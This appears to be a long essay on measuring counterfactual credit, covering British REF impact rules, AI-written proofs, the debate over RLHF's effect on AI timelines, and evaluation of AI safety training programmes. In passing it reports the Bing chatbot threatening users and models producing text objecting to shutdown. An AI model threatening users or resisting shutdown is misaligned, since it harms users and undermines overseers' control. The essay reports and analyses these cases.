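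The instinct also has a less attractive side. Wu and Gerstenberg cite an experiment by Armin Falk and Nora Szech in which people could accept money in return for the death of a mouse. More people accepted when trading in a market than when deciding alone. A trader can reason, much as the philanthropic banker does, that someone else will make the deal anyway.

Researchers' accounts of their own contributions need particular care because people tend to overestimate their part in joint work. They tend to give others more credit after being encouraged to think about what each person did. If a university asks each co-author what percentage of a paper they contributed, the answers may well add up to more than 100.

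### How British universities must prove their impact

British universities have to make claims about impact to get money. The Research Excellence Framework, or REF, is a periodic assessment of their research that determines how funding bodies distribute around £2 billion a year, according to Times Higher Education's *Fears over ‘polishing’ of REF statements spark audit calls*. Engagement and impact will count for 25% of the score in the next round, according to Ulster University's guide for staff. Each department or similar unit submits case studies of how its research has affected the world outside academia, ranging from one for the smallest units to eight or more for the largest.

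The guidance for that round, REF 2029 (2025), requires the research to have made a "distinct and material contribution" to the impact. It defines this as a contribution without which the impact "would not have occurred or would have been significantly reduced". The two previous rounds, in 2014 and 2021, used the same wording. Assessors grade a case as unclassified if they decide it fails this counterfactual test.

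The definition does not specify the baseline. Suppose a university's clinical trial persuades hospitals to adopt a treatment, and another university would have published the same finding a year later. If we assume that nobody would have replaced the first trial, the treatment never arrives without it and the case easily passes. If we include the second trial, patients lose one year of the treatment, and the assessors have to decide whether that is a significant reduction.

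Overdetermination is a bigger problem for the test. If both trials had appeared in the same month, and either would have been enough to make hospitals adopt the treatment, removing just one would not have prevented adoption. Neither university would then pass a literal reading of the test. Assessors would probably not apply it so strictly, but the wording provides no other way to handle the case.

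A case that passes is scored on the reach and significance of the impact, and the university does not have to state its share. Suppose a screening programme saves 1,000 lives, but would have saved only 700 without one university's research and only 100 without another's. If both universities' cases pass, each may claim the same 1,000 lives, because REF 2029 lets several units claim one impact and even use a common description of it. Each claim can be true, but anyone who added them up to find what British research had achieved would repeat the mistake of Savoie's four organisations.

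Under the new guidance, universities can name everyone who contributed, including students and technical staff, with no word limit, but assessors won't score this part. The underlying research no longer has to reach a minimum quality grade. NCCPE (2026), a British centre that supports public engagement by universities, reads the new rules as allowing a fuller explanation of shared and incremental contributions. But effects on other academics' research still don't count as impact. A tool like green fluorescent protein would qualify only through an effect outside academia, such as a new medicine.

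Universities must support their claims with outside sources, which makes it harder to invent an impact. These sources are much less help in establishing the counterfactual, because a hospital can confirm that it used a trial but may not know what it would have done otherwise. Universities also choose their strongest cases, so the results are a poor guide to the average piece of research. Simon Green of the University of Salford told Times Higher Education that it would be very difficult to uphold complaints about another part of the REF, the written statements on research environment. Exaggerated claims about what would have happened without a piece of research must be at least as hard to disprove.

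### A plausible story without a share

In contribution analysis, which the Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed around 2000, evaluators begin with a theory of change, the steps by which the research was supposed to lead to the outcome. They gather evidence that each step took place, consider what else could explain the outcome, and write a "contribution story". They then collect more evidence on the weakest parts of the story and revise it. If the story holds up, they conclude that the research contributed, without estimating its share or how much difference it made.

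Under contribution analysis, both of the simultaneous trials can count as contributions, provided the hospitals relied on both. A's discovery can also count even if B would have published it a week later, because the test is whether the research was one of the causes, not whether it was replaceable. This makes the method a sensible choice when nobody can estimate the baseline. Its weakness is that the story can be equally convincing whether the research brought a treatment forward by ten years or ten days, so a funder can't use it to choose between the two.

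### Credit for proofs that AI wrote

The person who signs a mathematical proof has usually found it, understands it and knows whose ideas went into it. When AI writes the proof, there may be no one who fits this description.

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe forces between particles, is mathematically well defined. A committee of five outside experts accepted the result. But Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) complained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the earlier work the proof builds on "is not properly credited". A computer had confirmed that the proof's logic was valid, but that check doesn't show where the ideas came from.

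According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told the newspaper that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". If he is right, the problem stayed open for thirty years mostly for lack of labour, and Balaban deserves much of the credit for the ideas. OpenAI's counterfactual impact could still be large, because that labour was scarce and nobody else had completed the proof.

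OpenAI says it wants no academic credit for its models' discoveries. According to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, the company leaves groups of outside experts to write up some of the results and credit the people whose ideas the models used. The experts must therefore work out the sources of a proof they did not help find.

Missing citations also distort estimates of impact. Scientific American reports that two of the most exciting results in another OpenAI paper, nearly 250 pages long, used ideas from recent mathematical literature without properly citing them. OpenAI had initially said that no one had made progress on the problems' main result for at least a decade. Anyone who believed this would have thought human rivals were further from the results than they were, and so would have overestimated how much sooner the results came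 because of the model.

In the dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations, OpenAI has since credited Tristan Buckmaster and his collaborator Levent Alpöge with concurrent work on a related problem and offered to recognise their priority. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* takes the offer as a sign that the company saw some basis for Buckmaster's complaint, though OpenAI might equally have wanted to end a damaging argument. Agreeing on who was first would not show whether OpenAI would have tried the problem without hearing about the mathematicians' work.

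STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has tried to deal with authors who don't understand their own papers. Its *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems without knowing the field or why the problem matters. For the 2027 conference, every paper must therefore come with a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author explains it. All authors must be human and must disclose any substantial use of AI, and nobody may submit more than five papers. Even so, STOC lists 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years.

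The video tests whether an author understands the result, which has little to do with whether the author was needed to find it. Khanna, Putterman and Song could presumably explain their network paper very well, even though they credit GPT-6.2 Astra with its main ideas. But the rule may reward something valuable. If proofs become easy to produce and few people can follow them, someone who explains one clearly could hasten its use by more than whoever obtained it hastened its discovery.

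The mathematician Johannes Schmitt has tried a more detailed approach. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* describes a paper in which he labelled every paragraph as written by a human or by AI, and linked to the prompts and transcripts. The labels show who wrote the words, but not necessarily who supplied the ideas. The transcripts are more useful because they let someone repeat part of the process. Someone could give the same model the same problem a hundred times, leave out a particular human suggestion, and count how often it still finds the proof. Finding out whether OpenAI's model depended on Balaban's work would be much harder, because it would require retraining the model without his papers and all later work based on them.

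## Judging a line of safety research by the dispute over RLHF

AI safety researchers often disagree about whether a piece of work did good or harm, and about what would have happened without it. The best-documented case is the dispute over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly.

A language model trained only to predict internet text may continue a question in any plausible way, such as with more questions. To turn it into an assistant, engineers have it write several answers to the same request and ask people which they prefer. Asking people about every answer would cost too much, so the engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. They then adjust the language model over many rounds until its answers get higher scores from the reward model. OpenAI used this method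 for ChatGPT, released in November 2022.

Paul Christiano, who took part in the earlier argument about replaceability and jobs, worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, hoping to make AI safer. Two months after ChatGPT came out, he defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), a post on the online forum LessWrong.

Christiano's history of the project includes many other people. He first wrote about the idea in 2015. When he joined OpenAI full time in 2017, he thought of testing it with feedback generated by a program, but his manager Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing. Alec Radford helped him try it on language models that year, without much success. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving started a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Christiano took over when Irving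 left for DeepMind, and Ryan Lowe later led the work of putting the method into products. Irving had been more confident than Christiano that these questions should be studied in language models, so he might well have built such a team without Christiano, though perhaps later.

### What the work was for

Christiano thinks the simplest plausible way to get AI to do what people want is to have people judge its actions and train it towards the ones they judge best. He expected simple versions of this to have problems, because people can't reliably judge actions whose consequences they don't understand, and because a model might behave well until it could do serious damage. He wanted to work on remedies, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge.

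But these remedies also rely on expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers Christiano talked to thought even the basic version was impractical, and they had no interest in its deeper flaws. He therefore wanted a working version, so that people could learn how to put such ideas into practice and observe the flaws instead of arguing about them.

This is a claim about time gained, and Christiano himself raised the objection to it that he found most compelling. Most of the follow-up work did not go well on models the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and began to work only later. He had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting on fairly small models, and was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. So safety researchers could perhaps have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on something better suited to small models.

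The delay reduces the value of the head start, as it did for the Perron–Frobenius theorem. Suppose others would have developed RLHF at a rate of 25% a year, and nobody could build on it for the first three years. The chance that others would still not have developed it by then is e^(−0.75), or 47%, so the delay removes about half of the expected benefit.

### The charge that it sped up dangerous AI

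Critics say that RLHF made AI more useful and so more profitable, which attracted money and sped up the development of dangerous systems. Christiano replied that in early 2023 RLHF still made little difference to revenue. He argued that companies could get nearly the same results by training models to imitate good answers, and that by the time RLHF mattered more, others would certainly have developed it.

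He also thought that other effects would cancel most of the benefit of a slowdown. If AI had seemed less useful, people would have underestimated it for longer, then invested faster once they realized their mistake. He would rather the first AI able to transform society came from a training run costing $10 billion than from one costing $1 billion, because lower initial spending leaves more room for a sudden increase. He also expected most of the effective safety work to happen once researchers could study systems that were close to dangerous.

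In a footnote added long afterwards, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI in those years, but not among the top 10. He estimated that he sped it up by a few tenths of a percent, perhaps bringing powerful AI closer by a few days, and called these figures wild guesses. They are consistent with each other, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

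Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the effect was far larger. He estimated that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it had raised OpenAI's valuation and set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed most of this to RLHF, which he saw as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

Habryka also denied that others would soon have done the same. He wrote that a year and a half had passed since GPT-3 and no other laboratory focused on capabilities had its own RLHF system except Anthropic, whose staff came partly from OpenAI. The gap was in fact nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his argument. DeepMind had described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, two months before ChatGPT, but Irving had worked on it. Sparrow is therefore poor evidence of what would have happened without the people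 whose impact is in dispute, as is Hilbert's work on general relativity in Einstein's case.

Christiano credited ChatGPT's success mainly to factors such as OpenAI training it to talk to ordinary users and making it easy to try, rather than to RLHF. People hadn't yet noticed how good language models had become, and he thought they would have noticed soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out in March 2023, fifteen weeks after ChatGPT. He suggested asking how much investment had been brought forward, and by how long.

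### From ten billion dollars to a few weeks

Christiano asked how much investment there was in total, and Habryka guessed $200–500 billion for 2023, including internal spending at companies such as Google and Microsoft. Christiano had not realised the definition was so broad. An extra $10 billion would be 2–5% of this total, and he said he would probably be happy to agree with that. He guessed that such an increase might bring artificial general intelligence, or AGI, closer by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only one year.

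If progress were proportional to spending, 2–5% more money for one year would save between 1 and 2.6 weeks. Christiano's lower figure makes sense if extra money brings diminishing returns, one of the uncertainties he mentioned. The percentage depends heavily on what counts as investment. Another commenter thought Habryka's total was inflated and guessed about $50 billion for the major technology companies, and $10 billion is 20% of that.

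Habryka answered that money attracted by ChatGPT would be three to five times as harmful as the average dollar in AI, because more of it would go directly towards AGI. He also gave some weight to the possibility that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. The estimates in their exchange, with Christiano's later footnote, were:

| World without | Estimate by | AGI or powerful AI arrives later by |
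|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work at OpenAI | Christiano | a few days |
| 2–5% of investment, for one year | Christiano | less than 1 week |
| 2–5% of investment | Christiano | 1–2 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1–4 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT | Habryka | 8–16 weeks |

Comparing "a few days" with "sixteen weeks" exaggerates the disagreement between Christiano and Habryka, because the figures have different baselines. Both men estimated the effect on the release of ChatGPT, and those estimates differ by a factor of about five. Multiplying Christiano's range by Habryka's factor of three to five gives 3–20 weeks. Most of the remaining disagreement was about where the money would go.

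None of these figures is an estimate of RLHF's own effect. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would put its effect at four to eight weeks or more. Estimating Christiano's effect would also require knowing how much later RLHF would have arrived without him. John Schulman's team built ChatGPT, and Christiano was confident that Schulman would have used RLHF or something equally good. Habryka found this unconvincing because Schulman also cared about safety and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial AI. Schulman would therefore still have been there to do the work if only Christiano had been absent, but perhaps not if everyone who worked on RLHF for the sake of safety had been.

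Another reason to expect a short delay is that, if Christiano contributed a fixed amount of progress, others could have made up that amount more quickly without him once AI research was moving faster. For example, four days' progress at the 2018 pace takes two days at twice that pace.

### Adding up the causes

Christiano also had a more general objection to the $10 billion estimate. He listed other influences on AI investment, including OpenAI's existence, Microsoft's willingness to fund it, decisions by Google's leaders and the surprising success of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He argued that the causes should together account for "100% of the variance in AI investment, not 100000%", but the total would be far too high if each got as generous an estimate as ChatGPT.

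Habryka accepted the test and tried to pass it. He guessed that investment varied by about 50% from year to year, depending on markets and products, and that products explained half of this variation. That attributed $50–125 billion to products, and $10 billion is 8–20% of that amount. He thought this share was reasonable for the most successful AI product in years.

Christiano then pointed out, in Habryka's favour, that variances add up and effect sizes do not. If n independent causes each move investment up or down by s, the standard deviation of the total, which measures its typical variation, is:

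√(s² + s² + … + s²) = s√n

In Christiano's example, a hundred causes, each with an effect of $10 billion, together produce a standard deviation of $100 billion. The individual effects add up to $1,000 billion, ten times as much, even though nobody has made a mistake.

Habryka's percentages were therefore too high, and his claim was easier to defend than he had thought. If $50–125 billion is a standard deviation, a $10 billion effect explains between 0.6% and 4% of the variance, so at least 25 independent causes as large as ChatGPT could fit within it, and perhaps more than 150.

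Even the corrected test can't show that any one estimate is too high, because variance measures how uncertain something was in advance. Suppose good computer chips were 99% certain to be available, and their absence would have reduced investment by $100 billion. The chips would add about as much to the variance as a factor that was equally likely to raise or lower investment by $10 billion, although their counterfactual impact is ten times larger. The calculation also assumes that causes are independent, but Google's extra spending may have required both the early RLHF work and leaders inclined to respond to ChatGPT.

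The test is still useful for catching someone who assigns $10 billion to each of several thousand events. Christiano's estimate of his own contribution passes, since a hundred people who each contributed 0.3% would account for only 30% of progress.

### Neutral or harmful?

Another commenter argued to Christiano that his work on RLHF made no difference if other people would have developed it anyway, and did harm by making AI more capable if they would not have. Christiano replied that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that most achievements in science and engineering are of this kind. He said one has to weigh the harm against the benefits, because most things have some bad effects.

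The reply is right, and one can see why by writing the two effects separately. Let T_s be the number of weeks by which the work brought forward useful safety research, and T_c the number by which it brought forward dangerous AI. If each of those weeks is worth g to safety and costs h in danger, then:

net effect = g × T_s − h × T_c

The work is neutral if both times are zero, but they can be positive even if someone else would have done the work eventually. If they are positive, whether the work's net effect is good or bad depends on all four quantities.

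Habryka also complained that people who worked on RLHF used to say it probably wouldn't happen without them, and now excused the harm by saying it would have happened anyway. Christiano answered that he had never thought this. But one can consistently claim that T_s is large and T_c is small. According to Christiano, his team worked on RLHF before it mattered much commercially, and companies would have developed it once it did. If so, the team's work gave safety researchers RLHF years sooner but customers hardly any sooner.

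Suppose the work gave safety researchers a 100-week head start and brought dangerous AI forward by one week. It did good unless losing a week before dangerous AI is more than 100 times as bad as delaying the safety research by a week. But if researchers could use only 10 of those weeks because their models were too small, and dangerous AI came four weeks sooner, the threshold falls from 100 times to 2.5. Christiano's admission about the follow-up work therefore matters more to whether the work did good overall than most of what he and Habryka argued about.

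He also gave a reason to think h is small. Bringing everything forward by a week leaves one week less to reduce the risk, but few people were working on that in 2018. This argument assumes the lost week is an early one. If the world instead loses one of the last weeks, when by his own account most of the useful work happens, the harm is much greater.

The words "in a different way" also allow an argument against Christiano. Some commenters argued that RLHF is more dangerous than imitation, or than careful prompting of a model that only predicts text, because it makes the model more likely to pursue goals. If they are right, and RLHF permanently displaced a safer method, the lasting loss could outweigh a change in timing of any number of weeks. Christiano suspected that the differences were small and thought most of the arguments were vague. Some commenters cited an Anthropic paper in which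 models trained with RLHF produced text objecting to being shut down. Another commenter pointed out that large models without RLHF behaved in much the same way in that paper.

### What later evidence has settled

Some of the factual questions have answers. One critic thought that OpenAI developed the GPT models as a safety strategy, which would have made the safety movement responsible for far more than RLHF. Christiano replied that Google researchers had introduced the transformer for ordinary language processing and that Radford's work on GPT had nothing to do with safety. The critic looked it up and agreed.

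ChatGPT also became even more popular than Habryka had expected. When analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had reached 100 million monthly users within two months, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

Companies with no safety mission took up the method. According to a commenter on *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a LessWrong discussion, the chipmaker Nvidia boasted that a model it had released topped a ranking of reward models. This supports Christiano's view that RLHF was useful enough for others to want it. But Nvidia did this after ChatGPT had shown everyone that RLHF worked, so it is weak evidence about when Nvidia or anyone else would have developed the method independently.

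It is still unclear how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success. Christiano relied on comparisons between two OpenAI models from 2022, which showed only modest gains from text-davinci-002, trained to imitate answers that people had rated highly, to text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF. Since both models depended on human ratings, the comparison leaves out much of what human feedback contributed. The models may also have differed in other ways. One user found ChatGPT far better at conversation, but another, who used OpenAI's models most days, had noticed the big improvement earlier, with text-davinci-002.

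In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, became notorious for insulting and threatening its users. Habryka took this as evidence for his side, because Microsoft had apparently trained the chatbot without RLHF and the result was commercially hopeless. Christiano thought Microsoft had trained it badly, since the chatbot repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not. Habryka was guessing, as an outsider, how Microsoft had trained it. If he guessed right, the episode suggests that RLHF is better at preventing terrible answers than at improving good ones, which could matter a great deal to a company with a reputation to protect.

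Reinforcement learning later became much more important. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies introduced reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning. Much of that training rewards answers that a computer can check, without human ratings. The timing doesn't show whether the early RLHF teams' software and experience sped up this work or companies would have done it just as quickly without them.

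### When the sign itself is in dispute

Christiano and Habryka cared about whether advanced AI goes well, which nobody can observe yet. They could at least argue about sums of money, and they used the date advanced AI arrives as a substitute for how well it goes. But the date is a poor guide to the value of safety research, which is meant to change what happens when such AI arrives.

Safety research can raise the risk of catastrophe even if it works as intended. Suppose a company will release a system only if it thinks the risk of catastrophe is below 5%. The risk is 8%, so the company holds the system back. Then researchers reduce the risk to 4%, the company releases the system, and the world faces a 4% risk that it had been avoiding. If the company would have released the system at 8%, the same research halves the risk. Whether the research raises or lowers the risk therefore depends on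 what the company would have done without it, and what its competitors would have done if it had waited. A company that bears only part of the harm from a catastrophe will probably accept more risk than everyone else would like.

Companies also have commercial reasons to do some kinds of safety research. A firm that stops its chatbot from insulting customers keeps most of the benefit, and would surely have done this without a safety movement. It has much less reason to pay for general theory about systems nobody has built, because its competitors could use that theory for free. So theoretical research may be less replaceable, but it's also harder to tell whether it's useful. Companies would often have paid for research with quick, visible results anyway.

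Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, is somewhere in between. Sceptics say that firms would have pursued it because customers don't want a black box. If that were the whole explanation, rival companies should have done similar amounts of it. But in one forum user's rough count of citations, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are ahead of OpenAI, and OpenAI is far ahead of everyone else. This suggests that these companies' founders and staff mattered, although companies also differ in size and in how much they publish.

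### A world without Anthropic, or without a safety movement

Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 with the stated aim of making AI safer. Critics say it has sped up the AI race. Defenders answer that without Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would still have been leading AI companies, with the lead to themselves. They ask whether governments would then have had as much access to test models, and whether as many researchers would now be studying dangerous behaviour. One person who made this case in detail was still unsure whether Anthropic had done more good than harm.

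Supposing that Anthropic had never existed leaves open what its founders would have done instead. If they had stayed at OpenAI, it would have kept some of its best engineers, along with people who might have made it more cautious. If they had left the field, OpenAI would have had neither. A critic who imagines them leaving the field and a defender who imagines someone less careful in their place can agree on every fact about Anthropic and still disagree about its impact.

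It would help to know whether Anthropic only kept up with its rivals or pushed them to go faster. According to the commenter on *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, Anthropic said that it had no policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art, and that Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond it. But a lead of a few months speeds up the field only if rivals work faster in response or learn something from it. Like Newton and Leibniz, OpenAI and Anthropic may also each have little effect on the pace of AI individually but a large effect together.

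Some people blame the whole safety movement for the race, since its early writers helped interest the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI in AGI. In 2025 David Manheim, who works on AI risk, wrote an alternative history to challenge this. In it, the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky never talks to Nick Bostrom or to the future heads of DeepMind and OpenAI, and neither company exists. Large language models appear quietly in 2021 as a product of cloud computing firms. They reach the scale of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, only in 2025, three years later than in reality. But computing is cheaper by then, and companies catch up fast. By 2028 the delay has almost disappeared, and hardly anyone has worked on safety.

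Manheim says that none of this is evidence, but his story does show that the size of a delay depends on where one measures it. In the story, the safety movement brought GPT-3.5 forward by three years but hardly brought forward the most dangerous systems. Someone who measured the movement's effect in 2025 would have blamed it for speeding up AI by three years.

The ending also depends on a change that has little to do with safety. In the story, the Dutch company ASML, which has a monopoly on the machines that make the most advanced chips, licenses its technology to several other firms, so chips become plentiful just when AI companies want them. If ASML had kept its monopoly, much more of the delay might have lasted. The "surgical intervention" that Woodward recommends would leave that monopoly in place.

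A reader who disagreed with Manheim guessed that without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or anyone like them, AI in 2025 would have been only six months to a year behind, compared with Manheim's estimate of three years. The reader argued that thinking machines were already familiar from science fiction, chess computers and philosophy courses, so other people would have had the same ambitions. Manheim replied that founders matter more than that, and that promising technologies can languish, as solar power did for a couple of decades.

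### When AI could do the research

A safety researcher must now consider what AI will soon do, as well as what other people would do. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work, but it doesn't work without people in any of the areas measured.

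Anthropic based the figure on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the company's warnings that there is no standard method for measuring this and that using AI to assess AI's work is risky. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog objects to such percentages on the more basic ground that a company that has AI chooses different work. If Claude runs thousands of experiments that nobody would have paid a person to run, its share of the work rises even though it hasn't replaced anybody.

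A 26% share of the work also doesn't translate directly into faster progress. If that part of a fixed workload took no time and the rest went at its old speed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes around 80% of the speed-up to AI, mostly to AI assisting people. Outsiders can't check this very well because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

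AI makes today's safety researchers more replaceable, in the sense that matters here, only if it speeds up safety research more than it speeds up everything else. Suppose a result would have taken others two more years to find, and AI halves that to one. If AI also doubles the pace at which capabilities improve, the researcher's lead is shorter in years but still covers as much progress towards dangerous systems as before.

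There is some reason to expect the opposite. METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks whose results are easy to check, and many questions in safety research are neither well specified nor easy to check. Anthropic does seem to direct its AI workers towards safety to some extent, though safety's share is still small. In a sample week in July, safety received about 6% of the computing power for all AI research and development, but about 12% of the part used for AI-driven work.

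AI is also getting better at choosing the next step in research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test at difficult points in real research projects. Claude's choice of next step matched the human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Forecasters have underestimated this kind of progress before. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

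The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI aims, by March 2028, to have an AI researcher that can advance both deep learning and alignment. Someone who starts a three-year safety project now would finish after that date. If OpenAI succeeds, the AI might do the same project in its first few weeks, and the three years of work would have gained nothing. With a six-month project, people could still use the result most of a year before that date.

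Before people rely on an AI system to do safety research, they need a way to tell whether its work can be trusted, and they can't simply leave that check to the system itself.

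## Judging people and training programmes in AI safety

For now, people have to do that checking, and funders have put at least $70 million into programmes that prepare newcomers for AI safety work. Most last less than six months. They offer some mix of teaching, mentoring and money, and many report the number of participants who later found jobs in the field. In 2026 an independent professional evaluator audited 17 such programmes to find out what evidence they had that they make a difference.

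| What the programme had published | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| Full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Response rate for the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats next to its headline figure | 2 |

The programmes that mentioned a counterfactual all relied on asking their participants. But each programme scores its applicants, rejects most of them and keeps their contact details, so it already has a list of rejected applicants to compare its participants with.

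Richer programmes tended to publish less. BlueDot Impact has raised $35 million and reports that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but it doesn't define such a role or give the number of graduates. AI Safety Camp runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year and is the only one of the 17 programmes to have paid for an outside assessment and published all of it. A staff member at MATS, a large research fellowship, said that the camp had more reason to commission an assessment because it had struggled to raise money. The assessment therefore doesn't prove that the camp is more conscientious.

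The audit also counted only what was public. According to the same reply, Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety, has investigated MATS in detail several times without publishing the results. Those investigations may be enough for the funder, but other donors can't check them. Another programme, ML4Good, responded to the audit by publishing its own assessment, which included a response rate and a full cost per outcome but no comparison group.

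### What participants say

MATS places newcomers with experienced researchers, who supervise their first projects. In 2024 MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 people (46%) replied. It reports that 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the fellowship.

Only 68% of the respondents had published any alignment research, so the 78% is presumably a share of those who had, which would be about 38 people. About 85 alumni did not reply, so the share of all alumni who would give the same answer could be anywhere from a quarter, if none of those 85 would, to more than three quarters, if all of them would.

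The estimate also depends on how many people chose each word. If everyone in the 78% meant a one in four chance that the publication would not have happened without MATS, then MATS was responsible for about 20% of the publications, but if they all meant three in four, the figure is nearly 60%. Many of these publications were LessWrong posts, which vary widely in value.

Ten percent of respondents said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said it had done so by one to six months. A few mentioned downsides. One would probably not have gone into technical research without the fellowship and was unsure whether the change was for the better. Another thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in their old job.

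A later survey, in 2025, had 123 respondents. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond, and that their views of the fellowship's effect on them are not a controlled estimate. When respondents explained how MATS had helped, 32 mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Skills make a person better at research, but a stronger CV may only help them get a job ahead of somebody else.

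AI Safety Camp participants work in small teams on research projects. The organisers commissioned an outside assessment from a firm called Arb Research, and they give one of its preliminary results as one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 of funding. At that rate, if a camp with 130 participants, the number in one recent edition, cost $200,000, it would produce between 7 and 17 new researchers, or 5 to 13% of its participants. This estimate is a far more modest claim than a job placement rate, because it leaves out people who would have become researchers anyway.

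But it still depends on identifying those people. The assessment itself warned that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, so some who seemed to move into research because of the camp may not have needed it. If half of the supposed new researchers would have become researchers anyway, the true cost is $24,000 to $60,000 for each additional researcher.

An estimate of cost per researcher can't be more reliable than the count of researchers it is based on. One model of efforts to expand the field estimates that a $5,200 social event at a conference produced 150 extra quality-adjusted years of research. That is about $35 per year of research, which suggests that something is wrong with the count.

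Individual alumni's accounts give a clearer idea of what such programmes can do. AI Safety Camp quotes Ariel Gil, whose project there grew into an organisation working on AI standards. He guesses that without the camp he would have started full-time work in the field at least a year later. In a comment on *Funding case AI Safety Camp*, an employee of Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, says that the camp got them into the field and that several colleagues attended it too. But one of the alumni wrote in the 2024 MATS survey that Apollo would not exist without MATS.

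Both claims may be true, since Apollo may have needed a founder from one programme and staff from the other. Adding up the two programmes' records would then count Apollo twice. This problem could be common, because 139 of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, had done at least one other fellowship.

### How selection can look like training

Motivated people are more likely to apply to a training programme, to get in, and to find work in the field whether or not they attend. A programme that picks them well will therefore have impressive alumni even if it teaches them nothing.

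Suppose 1,000 people apply to a programme with 100 places. Of these, 200 are highly motivated, and 70% of them would find a job in AI safety within eighteen months without help. Only 10% of the other 800 would. The programme is good at recognising motivation, so it admits 90 of the first group and 10 of the second, but then cancels the course before it starts.

Eighteen months later, 64 of the 100 accepted applicants have jobs in AI safety, compared with 156 (17%) of the 900 rejected applicants. This makes it look as if the programme raised people's chances by 47 percentage points, even though it was cancelled. If it had run and 80 of the 100 had found jobs, its real effect would have been 16 points, but it could have advertised a placement rate of 80%, or a gap of 63 points over the people it rejected.

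In the 2024 survey, 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend. The audit treats this as a warning, because people keen enough to do research unpaid are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. That is plausible, but people might also work unpaid because they value the mentoring and can't get it elsewhere, in which case the fellowship may have made a large difference to them. The survey response is better evidence of whether the stipend, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023, affected participation than of whether the fellowship made a difference.

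### When a placement adds to the field

Suppose a fellow finishes a programme and gets a job at a safety organisation. According to the audit, the programme has added a researcher to the field only if the fellow would not have got the job without it and the organisation would not have hired someone equally good instead.

A programme might place 100 people, 40 of whom would not otherwise have entered the field. If employers would have found someone just as good for 70% of those 40 posts, the programme has added 12 researchers rather than 40, and has only changed who got the other 28 jobs.

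Twelve is probably a little low, because the 28 people who missed out may have found other useful work, as the earlier argument about careers showed. The calculation also leaves out fellows who would have got their jobs anyway but do them better after the training. It doesn't fit people who start organisations, since they create posts instead of filling existing ones.

Alumni surveys show, at best, whether a person would have entered the field without the programme. Learning who would otherwise have filled a post requires asking employers, and none of the 17 programmes has published anything on this. The closest evidence the audit found came from 80,000 Hours, which noted that in 15 of its headhunting cases an organisation hired someone it had not otherwise been considering. Even in those cases, the organisation might otherwise have hired someone else who was just as good.

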